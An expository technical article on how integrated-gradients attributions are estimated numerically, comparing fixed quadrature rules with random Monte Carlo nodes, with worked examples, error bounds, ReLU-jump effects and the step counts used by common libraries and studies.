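# Random and fixed interpolation points in integrated gradients: estimation error and concentration bounds

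## What does integrated gradients compute, and why does it need nodes?

Integrated gradients explains one output of a machine-learning model. It gives each part of the input, such as a pixel of a photograph or a word of a question, an attribution, which is a number for how much that part contributed to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on image, text and chemistry models. One intended use was debugging. For example, they found from the attributions that a network that sorted questions by the type of answer required treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

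The attributions come from an integral. For most networks nobody can solve that integral on paper, so software estimates it by averaging the model's gradient at a limited number of points. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how many points there are and where they lie.

### The definition

F(x) is the model's output, a single number, for an input x with features x_1 to x_n. A model with many outputs needs a separate explanation for each. An attribution is a number for each feature that measures how much the feature contributed to F(x) relative to a baseline. The baseline is a reference input x' chosen to represent the absence of whatever the model responds to. Sundararajan and colleagues used an all-black image for vision models and all-zero word vectors for text. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather models, uses the climatological mean of each field. A baseline is necessary because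 the attributions divide the difference F(x) − F(x') among the features.

The gradient at x, which is the slope of the output in each feature, fails as a measure of attribution wherever the model has flattened out. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. With baseline 0 and input 2, the output changes by 1, and the only feature must be responsible. But the slope at x = 2 is zero, so the gradient attributes none of the change to that feature.

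Integrated gradients uses the slopes along the whole way from the baseline to the input. Let α run from 0 to 1. The point x' + α(x − x') then moves in a straight line from x' to x, and the path gradient g_i(α) is the partial derivative of F with respect to feature i at that point. The attribution of feature i is

IG_i = (x_i − x_i') · ∫₀¹ g_i(α) dα

or in words, the average slope along the line times the distance the feature moved. In the one-feature example the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 1/2, the distance is 2, and the feature gets its full credit of 1.

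The formula predates 2017. Economists know it as Aumann–Shapley cost sharing, from 1974, where F is the cost of a joint project as a function of what each participant demands, and the attributions are the participants' shares of that cost.

### Why the attributions add up

A bill has to add up, and so do exact attributions. The proof takes two lines, the chain rule followed by the fundamental theorem of calculus:

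d/dα F(x' + α(x − x')) = Σ_i (x_i − x_i') · g_i(α)

F(x) − F(x') = ∫₀¹ Σ_i (x_i − x_i') · g_i(α) dα = Σ_i IG_i

This property, called completeness, gives the size of an attribution a meaning. If the score is 0.8 higher at the input than at the baseline, the attributions sum to exactly 0.8, though some may be negative.

Integrated gradients requires F to have partial derivatives at almost every point on the line from the baseline to the input. The 2017 paper asks only that F be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, which allows for networks that use the ReLU function, max(0, z), with its kink at zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show that this condition is not enough, using F = max(x_1, x_2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). This function has a kink along the diagonal, which has zero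 area in the plane but contains the entire path, so the partial derivatives exist nowhere on the path and the integral is undefined.

A good running example is a function small enough to solve by hand: F(x_1, x_2) = x_1² · x_2, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). On the straight line both features equal α. The partial derivative in x_1 is 2·x_1·x_2, so g_1(α) = 2α², and the partial derivative in x_2 is x_1², so g_2(α) = α². The integral of α² from 0 to 1 is 1/3. The exact attributions are therefore 2/3 for x_1 and 1/3 for x_2, and they add up to F(1, 1) − F(0, 0) = 1, as they should. (The gradient at the input alone would have given 2 and 1, three times too much.)

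### Why a trained network offers no formula

That calculation was easy because the path gradients were polynomials in α, and polynomials have textbook antiderivatives. A trained network composes many nonlinear functions, often dozens. A computer can evaluate g_i(α) at any particular α, up to rounding error, with a forward and a backward pass through the model, but it has no usable formula for g_i as a function of α to integrate symbolically. In *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) put the difficulty down to nonlinear activations and normalisation layers.

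There are exceptions. The first is networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs and similar piecewise-linear operations. Along a line, such a network is a chain of straight pieces with a constant gradient on each, so one gradient per piece gives the exact integral. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a method for finding the pieces. On three fairly small networks for CIFAR10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, the exact integral required on average about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,000 gradients per image. For the largest of the three, that is far more computation than most people would want to use for one explanation.

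The other exceptions require a specially built network. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) removed the constant "bias" terms from every layer. In suitable networks, scaling the input then scales the output by the same factor, and a single gradient is enough with the zero baseline. Their result covers any function with F(αx) = α^k · F(x) for positive α and some k of at least 1. The attribution is x_i times the gradient at x, divided by k. The running example has k = 3, and the formula again gives 2/3 and 1/3.

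Feng and colleagues instead used only polynomial operations to build a graph network, which takes in nodes and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. With four blocks, the path gradient is a polynomial of degree at most 15, and eight well-placed points integrate it exactly. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on four of their five datasets and rose slightly on the fifth. But the integration is exact only for raw scores, before they are converted to probabilities, and only if the network contains no non-polynomial operations such as softmax attention. For ordinary language models, the integral still has to be estimated.

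### Nodes, and the advice of 2017

A node is a value of α at which we evaluate the gradient. Each evaluation requires one forward and one backward pass through the model. The backward pass gives the partial derivatives for all features at once, so the same nodes work for any number of features. The budget, m, is the number of gradient evaluations used for one estimate.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed the simplest estimate one could think of. Cut the line into m equal steps, take the gradient at the end of each step, and average:

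IG_i ≈ (x_i − x_i') · (1/m) · Σ_{k=1…m} g_i(k/m)

They reported that between 20 and 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral "within 5%". They recommended checking that the attributions roughly add up to F(x) − F(x'), and taking more steps if they don't. On the running example, 20 steps give attributions of 0.718 and 0.359, for a total of about 1.076, which is more than 5% too high. Every term is too high because both path gradients increase along the whole line and each node is at the upper end of its step. Increasing m to 31 brings the total within 5%.

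This advice is now mainly of historical interest, and even in 2017 it was only a rule of thumb. The same paper used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network, explaining that the network was highly nonlinear. Two years later, Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the advice against exact values on three networks. They used a nearly identical sum, with the nodes at the start of each step, and as many steps as were needed to make the total approximately right. The attributions were still off by 24 to 45 per cent on average. This is much worse than "within 5%" would imply, and it suggests that individual attributions can be far off even when their total is nearly right.

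Hesse and colleagues nevertheless repeated the old range in 2021, and Sarpong and Commey still give 20 to 300 as typical in their 2026 survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

The number of steps used in practice varies. The *Integrated Gradients* documentation for Captum, a popular software library, lists a default of 50, with a cleverer placement of the nodes than the 2017 sum. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) applies a related integral to routes through the inside of an image network. Its error in the total was already below 1% of the output difference at eight steps, the fewest tried, and the main experiment used 64. For the weather models of *GNN-VIEW*, the totals still varied significantly at four steps, and more steps made the user wait longer. A single number probably can't suit all these cases, because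 the number of steps needed depends on how much g_i varies between α = 0 and α = 1, which differs between models and even between inputs to the same model.

### Two ways of choosing the nodes

Fixed nodes come from a quadrature rule, a set of positions and weights chosen in advance and used on every run. Random nodes are values of α drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1]. The unweighted average of g_i at these nodes is a Monte Carlo estimate of the integral of g_i over [0, 1], because that integral equals the mean of g_i at a uniformly random α.

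All five integration methods that Captum lists use fixed nodes. Random nodes are used mostly where something else is random too. For example, *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), a study of how uncertain language models are about medical questions, compares each prompt with many reference prompts. It draws the reference and the node together, 512 times per explanation for the smaller of its two models.

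Fixed and random nodes need different kinds of error bound. A fixed rule makes the same error every time it runs on the same problem, but a random estimate's error changes with the draw, so any useful bound on it holds only with some probability. The *GRALIS* method (2026) combines random subsets of features with fixed steps along the path, so its error bound has one stochastic and one deterministic term.

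### Estimation error and the choices before it

Estimation error is the difference between a computed attribution and the exact value of the integral it approximates. Using more nodes normally reduces this error but doesn't change the integral itself, which depends on the baseline, the path, and the output being explained. Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist has separate entries for these choices, and another for the approximation budget and random seeds.

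In the running example, the choice of path can change the attributions substantially. If x_1 rises from 0 to 1 before x_2 does, the output stays constant while x_1 rises because x_2 is still zero. So x_1 receives no credit, and x_2 receives the full 1. In the opposite order, x_1 receives all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives 1/2 each, which is the Shapley value, another well-known way to divide credit. All of these splits are exact and add up to 1. They differ from the 2/3 and 1/3 given by integrated gradients because they define credit differently, so using more nodes won't remove the difference.

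Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness again from other sets of axioms. The straight line is therefore a well-motivated convention for people who accept the axioms.

Moving the baseline to (0, 1) also changes the attributions, because only x_1 then differs between baseline and input, so it gets all the credit. With the original baseline, replacing F with a probability, such as the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−F)), reduces the total to divide from 1 to about 0.231, and the attributions become 0.154 and 0.077.

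Achara and colleagues encountered a case of this. Adding a test result to a prompt about a fictional disease lowered their model's uncertainty score by 0.479. To use the prompt without the result as a baseline, they had to align the two texts position by position, which changed the baseline so much that the same comparison now showed a rise of 0.003. The integrated gradients attributions summed to within about 0.00001 of that rise. Using more nodes could have reduced this remaining error, but it could not have recovered the original fall of 0.479.

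## How large is the error with fixed nodes?

The error depends on the rule and on how smoothly the path gradient g_i(α) changes along the line. When g_i curves gently, ten well-placed nodes give an error well below 1%, and doubling their number cuts the error at least fourfold. In ReLU networks, g_i has jumps, so the error of every common rule shrinks only in proportion to 1/m. On three fairly small ReLU image networks, reaching an error of 5% took between about 90 and 280 nodes on average.

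The errors below are errors in the average of g_i over the line. The attribution's error is the error in this average times x_i − x_i', which is 1 in the running example. From here on, g without a subscript means the path gradient of whichever feature is being discussed.

### Four rules

The endpoint rule divides the line into m steps of width 1/m and takes g at one end of each step. The sum that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017 uses the right endpoint. The midpoint rule takes g at the centre of each step. The trapezoid rule averages g at the two ends of each step, which is equivalent to finding the area under straight lines joining neighbouring values of g. It needs m + 1 nodes, one more than the other two rules.

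The Gauss–Legendre rule gives up even spacing. It has m positions and m weights, so there are 2m numbers to choose, and the right choice makes the rule exact for every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1. With two nodes, the positions are 1/2 ± 1/(2√3), or about 0.211 and 0.789, and each has weight 1/2. The average of α² at these two positions is 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3, which is the exact integral. Two gradient evaluations are therefore enough for both features of the running example. (The same formula explains why eight nodes were enough for the polynomial graph network of Feng and colleagues, whose path gradient had degree 15.)

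In the table, M_k is the largest absolute value of the k-th derivative of g on [0, 1]. The fourth column is for feature 1 of the running example, where g(α) = 2α² and the exact integral is 2/3. The last column gives the most that a single jump of size J in g can add to the error.

| Rule | Error at most | Smoothness needed | Error on feature 1, m = 10 | Cost of a jump J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | M_1/(2m) | bounded first derivative | 0.103 | J/m |
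| Trapezoid | M_2/(12m²) | bounded second derivative | 0.0033 | J/(2m) |
| Midpoint | M_2/(24m²) | bounded second derivative | 0.0017 | J/(2m) |
| Gauss–Legendre | M_2m · (m!)⁴ / ((2m+1) · ((2m)!)³) | bounded derivatives up to order 2m | 0 (already with m = 2) | about 0.8J/m |

The factorials in the denominator of the Gauss–Legendre error formula grow very fast. If g has a convergent power series around every point of the line, each extra node eventually multiplies the error by a roughly constant factor below 1, so the error shrinks faster than any power of 1/m.

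### Where the rates come from

The endpoint and midpoint rates follow from Taylor expansion. Take one step, from a to a + h, where h = 1/m. Near a,

g(α) ≈ g(a) + (α − a) · g'(a)

The left-endpoint rule keeps the first term and drops the second. The integral of the dropped term over the step is g'(a) · h²/2. Adding this up over all m steps gives

error ≈ (h/2) · ∫₀¹ g'(α) dα = (g(1) − g(0)) / (2m)

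If g rises, the left-endpoint rule underestimates the integral by about this amount, and the right-endpoint rule overestimates it by about as much. For feature 1, g rises from 0 to 2, so the formula gives 0.1 for m = 10, close to the actual error of 0.103. Since the error is proportional to 1/m, each further correct decimal digit requires ten times as many gradient evaluations.

For the midpoint rule, expand around the centre c of the step and keep one more term:

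g(α) ≈ g(c) + (α − c) · g'(c) + ½ · (α − c)² · g''(c)

The middle term is as negative on one side of c as it is positive on the other, so its integral over the step is zero. This cancellation is the whole advantage of the midpoint rule. The last term has the integral g''(c) · h³/24, and the sum over all steps is

error ≈ (h²/24) · ∫₀¹ g''(α) dα = (g'(1) − g'(0)) / (24m²)

For feature 1, g' rises from 0 to 4, and the error is 4/2400, or 0.0017. Moving each node by half a step makes the error about sixty times smaller without requiring more gradient evaluations.

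The trapezoid rule has twice the midpoint error, with the opposite sign, because straight lines between points on an upward-curving function lie above it. The trapezoid rule is also the average of the two endpoint rules, so the error of the right-endpoint rule is exactly the trapezoid error plus (g(1) − g(0))/(2m), whether or not g is smooth. For feature 1, the right-endpoint error is 0.0033 + 0.1.

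### Sharp rises

These rates describe the error only once the steps are short compared with the bends in g. An image classifier's output can change much more along a small part of the line than along the rest. With a black baseline, the image gets brighter as α grows, and the output may rise sharply when the picture becomes recognisable.

A one-feature function with this shape is F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−100(x − 0.1))), with baseline 0 and input 1. It rises from almost 0 to almost 1 around x = 0.1, and the exact attribution is 1.00. With ten nodes, the midpoint rule gives 0.13, Gauss–Legendre gives 0.29, and the right-endpoint rule gives 2.5 because one of its nodes is at the steepest point. With 50 nodes, the midpoint rule gives 0.998, so its error has fallen more than 400-fold, compared with 25-fold under the 1/m² rate. The bound in the table holds here but is useless, because M_2 is 125,000 and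 the bound for ten nodes is therefore 52.

Part of this trouble comes from explaining probabilities. The *Integrated Gradients* documentation for the Xplique library recommends explaining the layer before the softmax, the function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. Using that layer often makes the path gradient less spiky, but it also changes what the attributions explain.

### Why ReLU networks lose the fast rates

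Along the line, a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so g is constant on each piece. Where two pieces meet, some unit switches on or off, and g generally jumps. A graph of g against α therefore looks like a staircase with steps both up and down.

The Taylor argument doesn't apply to such a function, because the function's derivatives are zero on every stair and don't exist at the jumps. Setting M_2 = 0 in the midpoint bound would wrongly give an error of zero.

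Suppose one step of the midpoint rule contains a single jump of size J, at distance d from the nearer end of the step. The rule uses the value at the centre for the whole step, which is wrong over a length d, so the error is J · d. Since d can't be more than half a step, the error is at most J/(2m). The error is largest when the jump is right next to the node and zero when the jump falls on the boundary between two steps. The trapezoid rule has the same maximum error, but it occurs when the jump is right next to a boundary, and the error is zero when the jump is at the centre of a step. Gauss–Legendre nodes are sparser in the middle of the line than near the ends, so a jump in the middle can cause a somewhat larger error.

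For example, let g be 1 up to α = 1/3 and 0 after that. Ten midpoint nodes give 0.300 instead of 0.333, and a hundred give 0.330. Using ten times as many nodes makes the error ten times smaller, whereas for a smooth function it would be a hundred times smaller. Ten Gauss–Legendre nodes give 0.352, an error of nearly 6%, although two nodes gave the exact answer on the running example.

Jumps also make the error vary erratically with the number of nodes. In the earlier one-feature example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the only jump is at α = 1/2. The midpoint rule is exact with 10 nodes, because the jump falls between two steps. With 11 nodes, the middle node is exactly at the jump, and the error is 1/22, the maximum. With 12 nodes, the rule is exact again.

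A real network has thousands of jumps, and in the worst case the errors they cause add up. Usually they partly cancel, because some are positive and others negative. If there were 2,582 jumps of equal size in positions unrelated to the nodes, the typical error would be almost 90 times smaller than the worst case, but it would still fall only as 1/m.

The network without bias terms that Hesse and colleagues use avoids jumps in g, because the line from the zero baseline never crosses a kink. A smooth activation function also removes the jumps by rounding off the kinks, which restores the fast rates in principle. In practice, a kink rounded over a very short stretch of the line acts like a jump until the nodes are closer together than that stretch.

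### Errors against the exact integral

Nobody knows the jumps or derivatives of a trained network in advance, so a user can't work out how many nodes to take from the formulas alone. Sotoudeh and Thakur could measure the error directly because they had the exact integral to compare with.

Their method follows the line from the baseline to the input through the network, one layer at a time. A layer that only multiplies by weights and adds constants keeps a straight segment straight, so it creates no breakpoints. In a ReLU layer, a breakpoint appears wherever one of the layer's inputs changes sign. If that input is Q_i at the start of the segment and R_i at the end, the breakpoint is a fraction −Q_i/(R_i − Q_i) of the way along. The method cuts the segment there and passes each piece to the next layer. In max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small window, a breakpoint appears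 wherever a different number becomes the largest.

After processing all layers, the method takes one gradient from the middle of each piece and weights it by the piece's length. With l ReLU layers of d units each, the number of pieces could in theory grow as d to the power l. In practice, most units stay on or off along the entire line, and finding the pieces often took only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units. Calculating a gradient for each piece then takes most of the time.

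The errors of 24 to 45%, at a step count where the attributions roughly added up to the change in the network's output, come from Sotoudeh and Thakur's first experiment, which used every image in the CIFAR10 test set and a black baseline. The error was 45% for the large network and close to 25% for the other two. An attribution that is off by a quarter may still show which part of a picture matters, but I would not use it to compare two pixels with similar attributions.

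In the second experiment they increased the number of nodes until the error against the exact attributions was below 5%. They noticed that jumps made the error erratic, producing "lucky guess" cases in which, for example, five nodes were very accurate while four or six were poor. To avoid counting these as successes, they also required the error to stay below 5% when they added up to five more nodes. The table gives the average number of gradient evaluations per image.

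| Network | Exact integral | Left endpoint | Right endpoint | Trapezoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| Large | 14,065 | 269 | 278 | 223 |

The estimates take much less computation than the exact integral. On the large network, the trapezoid rule reaches 5% error with about one node for every 63 pieces, so most pieces contain no node.

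But these averages are too low because they leave out images that needed more than 1,000 nodes, the ones a user most needs to be warned about. Even without these outliers, someone who always uses the average number of nodes should expect an error above 5% on many images.

The gain from the trapezoid rule is also much smaller than the smooth theory suggests. On feature 1 of the running example, the right-endpoint rule needs 31 nodes to reach 5% error, and the trapezoid rule needs only 5. On the three networks, the trapezoid rule saved 39% of the nodes at best and 17% on the large network (compared with the left-endpoint rule), and on some images it was less accurate than the endpoint rules. The jumps probably explain this, because switching from an endpoint rule to the trapezoid rule removes the error from the difference between g(0) and g(1) but leaves the error from jumps in between.

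Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend the trapezoid rule based on these results. They didn't test the midpoint rule or Gauss–Legendre. The midpoint rule should do about as well as the trapezoid rule, since a jump causes at most the same error, and the argument about jumps gives no reason to expect a large advantage from Gauss–Legendre. They also recommend measuring how the error depends on the number of nodes for a set of test images, and using those measurements to choose the number for everyday use, which seems more useful to me. But the method only works for piecewise-linear networks, which excludes models with attention or layer normalisation.

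### Moving the nodes to where the gradient changes

Evenly spaced nodes are wasteful if g changes mostly in one part of the line. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, try to fix this with a method called RiemannOpt. They start from the same Taylor expansion as above but let the steps have different widths. For nodes α_0, α_1 and so on, the error of the left-endpoint rule is then at most about

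½ · Σ_k |g'(α_k)| · (α_{k+1} − α_k)²

A step's contribution to the error grows with the square of its width, so steps should be short where g is steep and long where it is flat.

Swain and Singhi minimise this sum numerically, but the best spacing also has a simple formula. Let ρ(α) be the density of the nodes, so that the steps near α have width 1/(m · ρ(α)). The bound becomes (1/(2m)) · ∫ |g'|/ρ dα, which is smallest when ρ is proportional to the square root of |g'|. The minimum is

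(∫₀¹ √|g'(α)| dα)² / (2m)

compared with ∫₀¹ |g'(α)| dα / (2m) for even spacing. Both are proportional to 1/m, so better placement improves the constant and not the rate. If g changes steadily over one tenth of the line and is flat elsewhere, the constant becomes ten times smaller. For feature 1 of the running example, the bound only goes from 0.1 to 0.089. Anyone with a path gradient that smooth should switch to the midpoint rule instead.

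RiemannOpt has to estimate the slope of g, which is unknown until the gradients are computed. Swain and Singhi calculated gradients at 128 evenly spaced nodes for each of 200 ImageNet photographs. They averaged the absolute differences between gradients at neighbouring nodes over all pixels and images, then searched for the node positions that minimise the bound. This takes about as much computation as explaining the 200 photographs, and the resulting positions can be reused for every later image. Differences also work for ReLU networks, where g has no useful derivative, because a difference between two nodes includes any jumps between them.

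For plain integrated gradients on InceptionV3, an image classifier, the estimated slope was largest near α = 0.1. Swain and Singhi attribute this to the picture becoming bright enough there for the model to recognise. The curves for individual images looked alike, which supports using one set of positions for all of them.

They tested the method on about 40,000 photographs and measured the error as the completeness gap as a fraction of F(x) − F(x'). This measure can only understate the error in the individual attributions, because positive and negative errors cancel in the sum.

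| Nodes | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 0.708 | 0.374 | 0.166 | 0.066 |
| RiemannOpt | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.123 | 0.065 |

The gain is large with 16 nodes and almost gone with 128. The method therefore helps most when there are so few nodes that the result is poor anyway. A gap of 40% is better than one of 71%, but few people should trust either result. Swain and Singhi report that the method reduces computation by a factor of up to four. That figure holds for Blur IG, a variant whose path sharpens a blurred image instead of brightening a dark one, where 16 optimised nodes matched 64 evenly spaced ones. For the straight line, the table suggests a factor of less than two. The comparison doesn't include the midpoint or Gauss–Legendre rules, so changing the rule might have helped more than moving the nodes.

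Other researchers place the nodes separately for each image. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) first evaluates the model's output at evenly spaced points, which needs no gradients. It then divides the gradient evaluations among the intervals in proportion to how much the output rises in each. In one of the paper's examples, the output rose from 0 to 7.2 over the first fifth of the line, and the method placed 31 of the 50 nodes there.

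Walker and colleagues designed this for a different attribution method, which multiplies each gradient by the slope of the output along the line. Gradients from stretches where the output is flat therefore contribute nothing and can be skipped without harm. With that method, they judged 50 adaptive nodes to be as good as 600 evenly spaced ones.

For plain integrated gradients, they found no meaningful improvement from adaptive nodes. They tested this by adding or deleting the highest-ranked pixels and recording how the output of a ResNet-101 classifier changed. Adaptive nodes raised the insertion score (higher is better) from 0.513 to 0.532 and lowered the deletion score (lower is better) from 0.167 to 0.146. These scores measure how well an attribution picks out influential pixels, not estimation error, so the experiment doesn't show whether the integral became more accurate.

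Using the output to place nodes for plain integrated gradients calls for caution. The slope of the output is the sum of (x_i − x_i') · g_i(α) over all features, so it can be zero when large positive and negative terms cancel. An interval where this happens would get few nodes or none, even though it contributes to the attribution of every feature involved.

### How many nodes people use

The usual default is 50 steps. Captum combines this with the Gauss–Legendre rule, as does Alibi, according to Seldon's *alibi.explainers.integrated_gradients* reference page. Both libraries also offer the left-endpoint, right-endpoint, midpoint and trapezoid rules. Xplique uses 50 steps with the trapezoid rule, which its documentation describes as more accurate than the left-endpoint sum. PnPXAI's *IntegratedGradients* documentation lists a lower default of 20.

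Neither Captum's nor Alibi's documentation explains why the default is 50 nodes. That is more than enough for a smooth path gradient, since a 50-node Gauss–Legendre rule integrates polynomials up to degree 99 exactly. For the ReLU networks of Sotoudeh and Thakur, 50 nodes would have been too few on average with any of the three rules they tested.

Google Cloud also suggests starting with 50 steps in its Vertex AI service, and advises users to increase the number until the attributions add up closely enough. But the service accepts at most 100 steps, which is restrictive because several published convergence tests ended up using far more.

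Wang and Atanasova (2025) ran one such test on language models in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*. They used integrated gradients to find the words that mattered most for a model's answer, then asked the model to revise its explanation in light of those words. The models were versions of Falcon, Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters. To choose the number of steps, Wang and Atanasova tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 on 100 questions from each of three datasets and measured the completeness gap. For three of the models, the gap changed little beyond 500 steps. Qwen's gap was more variable and took longer to settle, so they used 1,000 steps for Qwen and 500 for the others. They suspect that differences in architecture are responsible. The number of parameters can't be the explanation, because all four models are of similar size.

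*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) tests two image models, and the size of the error differs considerably between them. The simpler model recognises handwritten digits and has three hidden layers of ReLUs. For this model, 64 steps were more than enough. Measured against the values at 512 steps, the errors in the contributions of individual routes through the network were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical contribution. The other model, ViT-B/16, is a transformer that classifies photographs. On pictures of pill bottles, its completeness gap was 1.8% of the output difference at 128 steps, 0.9% at 256 and 0.2% at 512.

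Even at 512 steps, the gap varied with the subject of the photographs, from 0.05% for mailbags to 1.1% for convertibles with the same model. These are gaps in the average over a class (50 photographs for pill bottles), so errors of opposite sign on different photographs may have cancelled, and the gap for an individual photograph could be considerably larger.

The number of nodes needed also depends on how the results will be used. A user who only wants a short list of important features can often use fewer nodes than one who wants to report the values, because a ranking can stabilize with far fewer nodes than the values need. On most of the digit images in the 2026 paper, the strongest routes at 64 steps were at least 90% the same as those at 512. Wang and Atanasova needed only a ranking, since they passed just the five highest-ranked words back to the model.

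Achara and colleagues explained one question relative to 128 reference prompts, which required 128 separate integrals. They used 512 points for 123 of the integrals and 2,048 points for the five that needed more refinement. The completeness gap then averaged 0.004, with a maximum of 0.025, on an uncertainty score that runs from 0 to 1. This single explanation took 73,216 gradient evaluations, which is too many for routine use, but using 2,048 points for every reference would have taken 262,144. The same approach works on a smaller scale, with every input starting at 50 or 100 nodes and more nodes added only for inputs whose attributions are still changing.

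## What changes when the nodes are drawn at random?

Random nodes give the right attribution on average, but a single run is usually less accurate than one with the same number of fixed nodes. On feature 1 of the running example, ten random nodes have a typical error of 0.19, compared with 0.0017 for the midpoint rule. The typical error shrinks as 1/√m, so each further correct decimal digit takes a hundred times as many gradient evaluations. However, the user can estimate the error from the sample and add nodes one at a time.

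### The Monte Carlo estimate

1. Draw α_1, …, α_m independently from the uniform distribution on [0, 1].
2. Compute the gradient of F at each point x' + α_k(x − x'). This gives g_i(α_k) for every feature i.
3. For each feature, average g_i(α_k) over the m nodes.
4. Multiply that average by x_i − x_i'.

Suppose the nodes drawn are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. For feature 1 of the running example, where g(α) = 2α², the three gradients are 0.08, 0.50 and 1.62. Their average is 0.733, and the exact attribution is 0.667. For feature 2, the estimate is 0.367 and the exact attribution is 0.333.

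The estimate is unbiased, which means that its expected value over all possible draws is the exact attribution. A uniform α has density 1 on [0, 1], so for every node

E[g_i(α_k)] = ∫₀¹ g_i(α) · 1 dα

An average of m such terms has the same expected value, and multiplying that expected value by x_i − x_i' gives IG_i. This holds for any m, including m = 1, and doesn't require g_i to be smooth.

For the variance, let σ_i² be the variance of the path gradient at a uniformly random α:

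σ_i² = ∫₀¹ g_i(α)² dα − (∫₀¹ g_i(α) dα)²

The draws are independent, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, m · σ_i². Dividing the sum by m divides its variance by m², and therefore

Var(estimate of IG_i) = (x_i − x_i')² · σ_i² / m

The standard error is the square root of this variance, |x_i − x_i'| · σ_i/√m. For large m, about two runs in three fall within one standard error of the exact value. Przybyłowicz (2022), in *Monte Carlo methods and stochastic simulations*, proves both results for any function whose square has a finite integral, which includes the piecewise-constant gradients of ReLU networks. He also notes that the method is exact only for functions that are constant almost everywhere. Random nodes therefore can't be relied on to integrate even a sloping straight line exactly, however many are used, whereas two Gauss–Legendre nodes integrate every cubic exactly.

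### How it compares with fixed nodes

For feature 1, the integral of g² is 4/5 and the square of the mean is 4/9, so σ² = 16/45, or about 0.356. The table compares the resulting standard errors with the errors of two fixed rules. The last two columns are for the previous section's one-jump path gradient, which is 1 up to α = 1/3 and 0 after that.

| Nodes | Feature 1, m = 10 | Feature 1, m = 100 | One jump, m = 10 | One jump, m = 100 |
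|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right endpoint | 0.103 | 0.010 | 0.033 | 0.0033 |
| Midpoint | 0.0017 | 0.000017 | 0.033 | 0.0033 |
| Random (standard error) | 0.19 | 0.060 | 0.15 | 0.047 |

Random sampling would need 128,000 nodes to bring the standard error on feature 1 down to the error of the midpoint rule with ten nodes. It needs 320 nodes for a standard error of 5%, whereas the midpoint rule gets within 5% with three.

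Jumps narrow the gap between fixed and random nodes by slowing the fixed rules' convergence to 1/m, which is still faster than the 1/√m of random nodes. Random nodes don't do better on a sharp rise either. For the steep logistic function in the previous section, their standard error is 1.25 with ten nodes and 0.56 with 50, while the midpoint rule's errors are 0.87 and 0.002.

Fixed nodes lose most of their advantage if the path gradient is so erratic that its values at neighbouring nodes are practically unrelated. Evenly spaced nodes then behave much like a random sample, with an error of about σ/√m. Once the nodes are close enough for neighbouring gradients to be similar, the fixed rule is again more accurate than random sampling.

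### Why many features don't favour random nodes

People usually choose Monte Carlo because its convergence rate doesn't get worse as the number of integration variables grows. Przybyłowicz compares it with a rule that puts a grid over a d-dimensional cube. If the function changes by at most L per unit of distance (measured along the coordinate that changes most), the grid guarantees an error of at most ε with (L/ε)^d evaluations. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 10 evaluations in one dimension, 1,000 in three and ten billion in ten. He adds that no other deterministic rule can avoid this growth for such functions.

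The Monte Carlo standard error is σ/√m in any dimension. A function with L = 1 varies by at most 1 over the unit cube, so its σ is at most 1/2, and 25 random points are enough for a standard error of 0.1. Random points therefore have a large advantage over fixed points in ten dimensions, but no advantage in one dimension.

Integrated gradients always integrates over a single variable, α, which gives the position on the line from the baseline to the input. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, but their values only determine where the line starts and ends. Each feature has its own one-dimensional integral over the same α.

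In *Faster Training of Neural ODEs Using Gauß-Legendre Quadrature*, Norcliffe and Deisenroth (2023) apply the same argument to training neural ODEs. A neural ODE is a network that describes how a state changes continuously over time, and one common way of training it requires an integral over time for every parameter. Because each integral is over time alone, they treat the task as many easy one-dimensional integrals and solve them together with at most 64 Gauss–Legendre nodes per time interval.

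By contrast, *GRALIS* samples subsets of features at random, and there are too many subsets to try them all, because each feature can join any of 2^(n−1) subsets of the others. With m sampled subsets and k midpoint nodes on the path, its error bound is of order 1/√m + 1/k². The 1/k² term assumes that F has three continuous derivatives, so it doesn't apply to ReLU networks.

### What random nodes are good for

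Random nodes don't align systematically with a repeating pattern in the path gradient, as evenly spaced nodes can. Suppose g repeats every tenth of the line, with the value 2 in the middle half of each tenth and 0 elsewhere, so that its integral is 1. Ten midpoint nodes all land where g is 2 and give an estimate of 2, while five all land where g is 0 and give an estimate of 0. Ten random nodes give an unbiased estimate, though its standard error is large, at 0.32. A trained network is unlikely to have such a regular pattern, and a user can guard against it more easily by changing the number of midpoint nodes. In this example, eleven give an estimate of 1.09.

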